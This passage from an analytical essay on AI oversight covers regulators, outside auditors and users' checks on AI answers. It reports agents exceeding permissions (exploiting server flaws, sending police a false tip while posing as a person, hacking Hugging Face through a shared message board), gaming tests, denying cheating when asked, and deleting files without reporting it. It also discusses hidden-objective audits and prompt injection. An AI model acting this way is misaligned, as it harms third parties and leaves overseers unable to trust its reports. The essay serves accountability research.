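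The law is unclear about some of these systems. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempting those built and used solely for scientific research. A model that both writes code for the company's products and runs experiments is hard to classify. Constantin reports that lawyers similarly argue, about the summer's incidents, that the research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the office's powers would be weakest in the places where the agents escaped.

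Broad powers don't help a regulator who has no reason to use them. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they would have to know which company to ask. The best argument for continuous supervision of AI developers in particular is that it can give officials a reason to ask. A supervisor who attends a company's weekly safety meeting can hear about an internal model before it causes an incident.

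### Learning about accidents from the company

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or a password-like token. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

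On 18 July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

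*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) describes a model that posed as a person who knew something about a murder, so nothing on the tip form connected it to an AI company. The police received the tip and marked it as spam. Only Anthropic had the logs that could explain it, and everyone else had to wait until the company checked them.

Shorter legal deadlines wouldn't have helped much, because the deadlines in California and New York start when the developer discovers an incident, not when it happens. A false tip that hurt nobody also probably isn't serious enough to count under either law. Anthropic's report is evidence of some openness, since it disclosed more than those laws seem to require. But the report left out the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check whether the impact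 was minimal.

Counting reported incidents can also mislead a regulator about which company is safer. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and detects 80, while another has 400 and detects 40. If both report every incident they detect, the second looks twice as safe even though it had four times as many incidents. If the regulator punishes companies for each report, it gives them a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

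A supervisor with access to the logs could search a sample independently and see how many incidents the company had missed, much as the newspapers' experts checked OpenAI's count of copied passages. Fear of punishment can discourage reporting, so American aviation has a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to penalise anyone. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. AI companies might report near misses more readily under similar terms, though a regulator would have to make sure reporting didn't excuse negligence.

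### Does closeness corrupt supervisors?

Economists call it regulatory capture when regulators serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. Officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, or gradually come to see things as its managers do. Supervision makes both more likely than fixed rules do, since supervisors have more contact with the company and more discretion, and the public rarely sees what they decide.

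Evidence supports the worry that regulators will favor firms that might later hire them. A 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Patent examiners also assess technical claims by a better-informed party, so the comparison with AI regulators is fairly close.

However, Ed deHaan and coauthors reported in 2015 that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later left for private law firms had, on average, pursued tougher cases than their colleagues. A lawyer who wants a well-paid job may do better by showing skill than by doing favours. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether future employers can observe good work. They can when a case ends in court, but seldom when a supervisor asks a good question in a private meeting.

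The best test of how regulators differ comes from American banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both groups examined the same banks, differences between banks can't explain this. Banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, which suggests that the leniency was often a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. Concern for the local economy explained more of the leniency, and a lack of resources explained some.

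Physical closeness between inspectors and a plant's staff may matter less than people expect. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, even though resident inspectors worked at the site. The regulator's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost. Senior officials at headquarters, who didn't work with the plant's staff every day, made that decision.

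More attention from supervisors also seems to make banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, even if they would be mid-sized in another district. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared these banks with similar banks elsewhere and found that they had less risky loans and grew just as fast. This suggests that closeness doesn't mainly corrupt supervisors, since extra attention would then have made the banks riskier or changed nothing.

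Wills lists several protections against capture, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. The last also helps with accuracy, because a supervisor who has seen four developers' tests for long conversations will notice when the fifth one's test is unusually easy. Rotation, however, means supervisors spend more of their time learning about new companies. If a supervisor needs a year to understand a company, learning takes a fifth of their time when they move every five years and half when they move every two.

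### Pay and staffing

Understaffing may be a bigger problem for AI regulators than staff who are too friendly to the firms they supervise. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and says even fewer independent experts could evaluate those models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act also expanded the office's duties to cover many products whose maker built the underlying model.

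Leading AI companies can pay researchers several times a civil servant's salary. A regulator could pay its staff more by charging the companies fees, which is how American bank and nuclear regulators fund at least part of their budgets. Fees set by law would avoid the budget arguments that the committee supervising Google has faced. But a ban on joining the industry afterwards would put off some of the best candidates, as with that committee.

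A supervisor with few staff has to rely on the company to select and summarise most of the evidence. Random checks make that less risky. If a company sends 200 summaries a year and leaves something important out of 10 of them, a team that picks 20 at random and compares them with the original records has about a 66 percent chance of catching at least one. If the team picks 50, the chance is about 95 percent. But the team can check only summaries of systems it knows about, and it will catch an omission only if someone on the team can recognise what is missing.

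## Can outside auditors be trusted when they depend on the firm they audit?

A regulator with too few staff to check a company's summaries can turn to an outside auditor to examine the company's evidence and report on it. A good auditor has expertise the overseer lacks and sees evidence the overseer can't, so one report can partly make up for both limits for regulators, courts and customers. But they can't repeat the auditor's work, so they have to judge whether the auditor was competent and free to report what it found.

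An auditor can depend on a company for money or for access. If the company pays the auditor, the auditor may lose its next contract if its report is harsh. An auditor who takes no fee may still lose future access to the company's models, documents and staff. The best evidence on the effects of payment comes from audits of factories in India, while the evidence on access comes mostly from AI auditors' own accounts.

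### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in this study chose and paid a certified private firm to do the audit. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping measurements and making up results.

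Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an audit reform. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years. Each of these plants was given a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

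The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges took readings at plants in both groups. The table shows how many readings were within the legal limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

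The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, a regulator who believed an auditor's report that a reading was within the limit would have been wrong at least 34 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 8 percent under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from more honest firms taking part.

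Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over it risked little by reporting honestly. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system explain part of the average difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

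Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Which parts would work for AI?

Payment from a common pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat trial to apply to AI, since a government could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, but far fewer organisations can assess the most advanced AI models than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the trial's first year. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

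Re-checking auditors' measurements is harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college that re-checked its work measured the same pollutants at the same place by the same method, so a consistent difference pointed to false reporting. AI auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify, and that training may simply have taught models to game the existing tests. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity.

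Without an agreed measure, two honest auditors could disagree, and paying them for matching each other would reward copying instead of accuracy.

Narrow factual claims are easier to re-check than broad ones. A second team can count the incidents in the same sample of logs, or confirm that the company ran a named test on a named model. A regulator could also secretly give a model a known flaw and see which auditors find it.

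### What each level of access reveals

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model queries, and failed. Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable success rate, but the researchers could check the teams' findings against a known answer, which is seldom possible in a real audit.

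| What the auditor can use | What it can help detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Harmful behaviour that the tests provoke | Hidden objectives, and models the company hasn't mentioned |
| The model's written reasoning | Cheating, or deliberate underperformance on tests | Anything the reasoning leaves out |
| Weights and training data | Hidden objectives and where they came from | How the company uses the model |
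| Internal documents | Weak arguments and unsupported conclusions | Facts nobody wrote down or handed over |
| Staff and internal tools | Which evidence matters, and what the documents omit | What staff are afraid to mention |

Outside testing can still uncover serious problems. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services during its tests.

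A model's reasoning contains information that its answers don't. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The answers made METR more confident, but METR had to take the company's word for them.

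### Who audits AI developers, and who pays

AI companies now use several kinds of outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators. OpenAI has used METR and the company Irregular. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

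METR has largely removed its dependence on the AI companies' money. It is funded by donations, refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies, and takes no payment for its assessments, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Auditors' dependence on the firm for access is harder to remove. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study what the agents had done. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the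 attack.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice and gave it more data after the team raised concerns about gaps. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The official period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

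Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission is good evidence that an auditor who takes no fee can still feel pressure to be gentle, though it doesn't show how much the report changed.

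An auditor's dependence on companies can also affect which companies take part. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", partly because it needed good relations with companies. If a company can leave without an announcement, readers can't tell whether it left because it expected a bad result or never joined, so they can't hold its absence against it.

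### Who decides what the public reads?

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's account of the danger that its models might act against people's wishes. The reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review, though it did neither. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only those it finds acceptable.

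METR had agreed to that review under older terms. Under new terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, the company has no veto and METR gets much deeper access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

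An auditor can see much more evidence than its readers do. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 5 November 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check which one it best supports.

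METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

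Gyges (2026) still answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and that many of its people have friendships with Anthropic staff that would disqualify them under the rules for accountants. METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The objection about authority is stronger than the one about friendships. Some friendships are hard to avoid in a small field, and an auditor can disclose them or reassign people. But if Anthropic withdraws METR's access, METR can't compel it to restore that access, whereas the EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand evidence.

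A company can also use an audit to deflect requests for the evidence itself. When members of Congress asked OpenAI for the logs of the Hugging Face attack, the company pointed them to its own publications and the outside assessments. Representative Casar's office complained in reply that OpenAI had failed to release the logs.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

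OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't link the firings to METR or give specific reasons.

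The three dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and said they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending or restricting its work with outside auditors.

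The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the dispute could affect audits either way, because auditors rely on informal conversations with staff. An employee can point an auditor to the files that matter, which nobody did for the newspapers suing OpenAI. Employees who don't know exactly why their colleagues lost their jobs may now answer only the questions an auditor asks. The auditor would then miss more, even with the same formal access.

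Companies have reasons to control what their staff tell outside auditors, who hold secrets that rivals and criminals want. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May attackers had tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive. A written agreement on what staff may discuss with an auditor would protect both sides better than individual judgement does. The company could also agree to tell the auditor whenever it disciplines an employee who worked with the auditor, and to let the auditor interview randomly chosen staff in private.

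### Licensed private regulators

A law could stop companies from deciding which auditors may examine their systems. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. Private organisations could offer salaries closer to the industry's and change their tests faster than a government agency could, and they would have a reason to compete by developing better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences.

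In the Gujarat trial, the state could already revoke auditors' licences, but false reports were still common because the plants chose and paid the auditors. A licensing scheme would work better if the government also assigned the regulators and paid them from a common pool. The government would still need to find out which regulators were too lenient, and serious AI accidents are too rare to show this quickly.

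SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would as first written have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a licensed private body had certified their model. Under such a rule, a mistaken certificate could defeat a valid lawsuit as well as mislead the public.

### Are auditors falling behind?

Better incentives don't help if auditors can't measure what they need to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

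METR also needs people to do the tasks, so that it can measure task length by how long they take. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require 2,700 hours of skilled work. If the trend continued for a year, tasks at the new limit would be about ten times as long. Each would take one person nearly seven weeks, and timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would require about 27,000 hours.

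AI can't yet take over designing tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). As public tests become less informative, auditors have to rely more on internal documents and on what the company's staff tell them, which makes them more dependent on the company's goodwill.

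Outside researchers also complain that they lack the computing power to study the largest models. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI gave the researchers unusually high usage limits and free credits, of which they used about $400,000. METR's recent donations are more than 170 times that amount, so a well-funded auditor could pay for such work itself, as long as the company let it use the models that much.

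Even a well-funded auditor needs the developer's help to find out why a model misbehaved. METR wants investigators to be able to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. An outsider can't do this without the developer's data and probably its computers. The developer could run the experiment to the auditor's instructions, but the auditor would then need the training logs to check that the developer had followed them.

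## What can an ordinary user check?

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's records, and METR can at least ask for them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax form has only the answer, rarely has more than a few minutes to check it, and often never learns whether it was right. A programmer knows at once that something is wrong when AI-written code crashes, but a patient who follows a chatbot's advice to wait and then recovers can't tell whether the advice was good or they just got lucky.

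### Buying what you can't judge

Economists call products like this credence goods. The buyer can see the result but can't tell whether the product was the one they needed. Car repair and medical care are standard examples. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary, or charged for a new filter without installing one. For medical care, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That could mean surgeons operate less readily on people who can question them, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

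Dulleck and colleagues tested four protections for buyers in a laboratory market with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to need an expensive product or a cheap one, and only the seller learned which. The expensive product cost the seller 6 points and always solved the buyer's problem. The cheap one cost 2 points and solved only small problems. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

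Under liability, sellers had to supply a product that solved the problem. Under verifiability, buyers could see which product they had received, so sellers couldn't charge for the expensive one and deliver the cheap one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among the four sellers. The experiment covered all 16 combinations, and the table shows half of them. "Gains achieved" is the share of the possible trading profit that buyers and sellers earned between them.

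| Protection | Buyers who traded | Gains achieved | Buyers with a big problem who got the cheap product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 93% | 46% | 36% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
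| Liability and competition | 99% | 92% | Impossible |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well, because sellers could win buyers' trust by setting prices that gave them the same profit on both products, such as 6 and 10 points. They did so only about 4 percent of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave the seller a profit of 4 points on the cheap product and 2 on the expensive one, so the seller still had a reason to give buyers too little, even though buyers could see what they got.

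Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but they didn't get better products unless other protections were also in place. Buyers with no protection earned 1.0 points a round on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

The result carries over to AI only in part. Liability was perfect in the laboratory because sellers couldn't supply too little, but a real user has to notice the harm, sue and prove the case, even with help from presumptions like those in the EU's new directive. The laboratory also made it easier for reputation to work, because buyers saw their earnings after every round and could work out when a seller had given them too little. After that happened, only 32 percent of them traded in the next round, compared with 57 percent after a good purchase. Chatbot users often get no such signal, so their loyalty is probably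 even weaker evidence of quality.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

To help users, developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests before release, and their products may show warnings, explanations, citations or statements of confidence. Researchers judge these aids by whether they lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which they call appropriate reliance.

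An aid can fail this test and still look successful. Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and users accept 80 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. They judge 71 of the 100 answers correctly. If an explanation raises those rates to 90 and 70 percent, they judge 72 correctly, but they now accept 21 wrong answers instead of 15.

In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing people an AI's confidence helped them decide when to trust it but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

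In a large 2025 experiment with language models, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) describes people as largely sensitive to whether a model's answers are consistent, and less so to whether they are correct, so people may still accept a false answer if it is consistent.

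Newer results on explanations are a bit more encouraging, at least when evidence is easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a study by Warren and colleagues in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a factual claim and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. But people who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more. The users who most need to check the model's verdict may therefore be the least likely to open the evidence.

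The best case for citations comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), which tested a chatbot that answers questions about data. Each citation opens a window showing the steps and results behind a claim. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than without any explanation. In another, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with no explanation or with the computer code for the analysis. Code also gives users access to the analysis, but most people can't read it easily. The experiments didn't measure what people then did with the claims.

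Warnings mostly make users more cautious in general, like the jurors who came to distrust both experts, without helping them tell which answers are wrong. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and responses that held back the direct answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and that some participants became more confident after poor decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) is more favourable to the disclaimer, describing it as sometimes effective, but notes that the other two often slowed users down.

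A model's stated confidence could help users judge its answers if the model is usually right when it expresses confidence and often wrong when it expresses doubt. *PaperTrail* cites one laboratory study in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and another in which highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors. But one person can hardly test whether a particular model's confidence is reliable. Suppose a model expresses 90 percent confidence in each of ten answers but is right only 75 percent of the time. A user who later learned all ten correct answers would still find that the model got at least nine right about one time in four.

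System cards are the hardest of these aids to use. A parent reading one would find figures like GPT-4o's 73.5 percent on self-harm instructions, which the Raine family's own lawyers described inaccurately. Cotra thinks even specialists find it hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI over a period of months. Journalists and researchers can still use a card by comparing it with the company's advertising and telling the public what they find.

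### A public ranking of cheating

Users can also rely on someone who has tested many products by the same method. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which here means an agent cheating to complete an ordinary task. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

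Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on this test, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

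A user can learn something from these results that personal experience would not have shown. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too big to be chance, and it's a good reason not to leave Gemini 3.8 Flash unsupervised with important files. Small gaps mean much less, because always cheating in just one of the 25 scenarios adds 4 percentage points to an agent's score, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so a user whose agent mostly reads strangers' emails might reasonably choose differently.

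Users have to take other things on trust. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops users from seeing how closely the scenarios resemble their own work. Users also have to trust the scoring. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually detect cheating through human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one.

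Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working on 12 more tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Nvidia's models were among the worst for cheating, which is some evidence against favouritism. Gray Swan also publishes its results for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least check the averages. A second company running its own private scenarios would be a much better check.

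Users can also pool their experience. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into categories. About 17 percent involve destructive actions and only 6 percent involve reward hacking. The difference probably reflects what people notice more than what agents do, because a successful cheat looks like finished work and is harder to spot than a missing folder. Users also can't work out from these reports how often any product misbehaves, since nobody knows how many tasks went well.

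### Asking another AI

Asking the AI whether it did the job properly is the easiest check, but a poor one. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). All five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

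A different AI may do better. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which cheating was easy, for example by editing the files that test the code. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and extra tests that the agents hadn't seen added little. To get the same help, a user would have to give the second AI the first one's code or a log of its actions, which many products don't show.

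As with Goldman's experts, a second opinion is less useful if the two systems share their mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a second AI misses 20 of those and wrongly objects to 45 of the 900 right ones. Only 2.3 percent of the answers it approves are wrong, compared with 10 percent of all the answers. Now suppose half of the wrong answers come from a misconception both systems share. The second AI misses all 50 of these and 10 of the others, so 6.6 percent of the answers it approves are wrong, but the user sees the same agreement as before.

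Different language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of test questions. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Checking an answer with another company's model is still sensible, partly because models tend to favour their own writing, as Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024. But it won't help much with an error that both companies' models learned from the same web pages.

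A second AI can also copy the first one's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. These agents were doing tasks, not reviewing them, so the results don't show that an AI critic would be influenced in the same way. They do suggest that a user who wants a task done twice should hide the first attempt from the second agent, and that a low cheating score for an agent working alone may not hold in a team.

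Disagreement between two AIs is often more useful than agreement because it shows the user which answers to check. In the first version of the example, the second AI objects to 125 answers, and 80 of them are wrong. The user can ask it for the exact sentence that is mistaken and a source that contradicts it. With these, the user may be able to settle the matter in a minute, much as lay judges in the debate experiments could use a quotation once somebody had found it. If the dispute is about how to interpret a scan or a contract, the user still needs a doctor or a lawyer to decide between the two answers.
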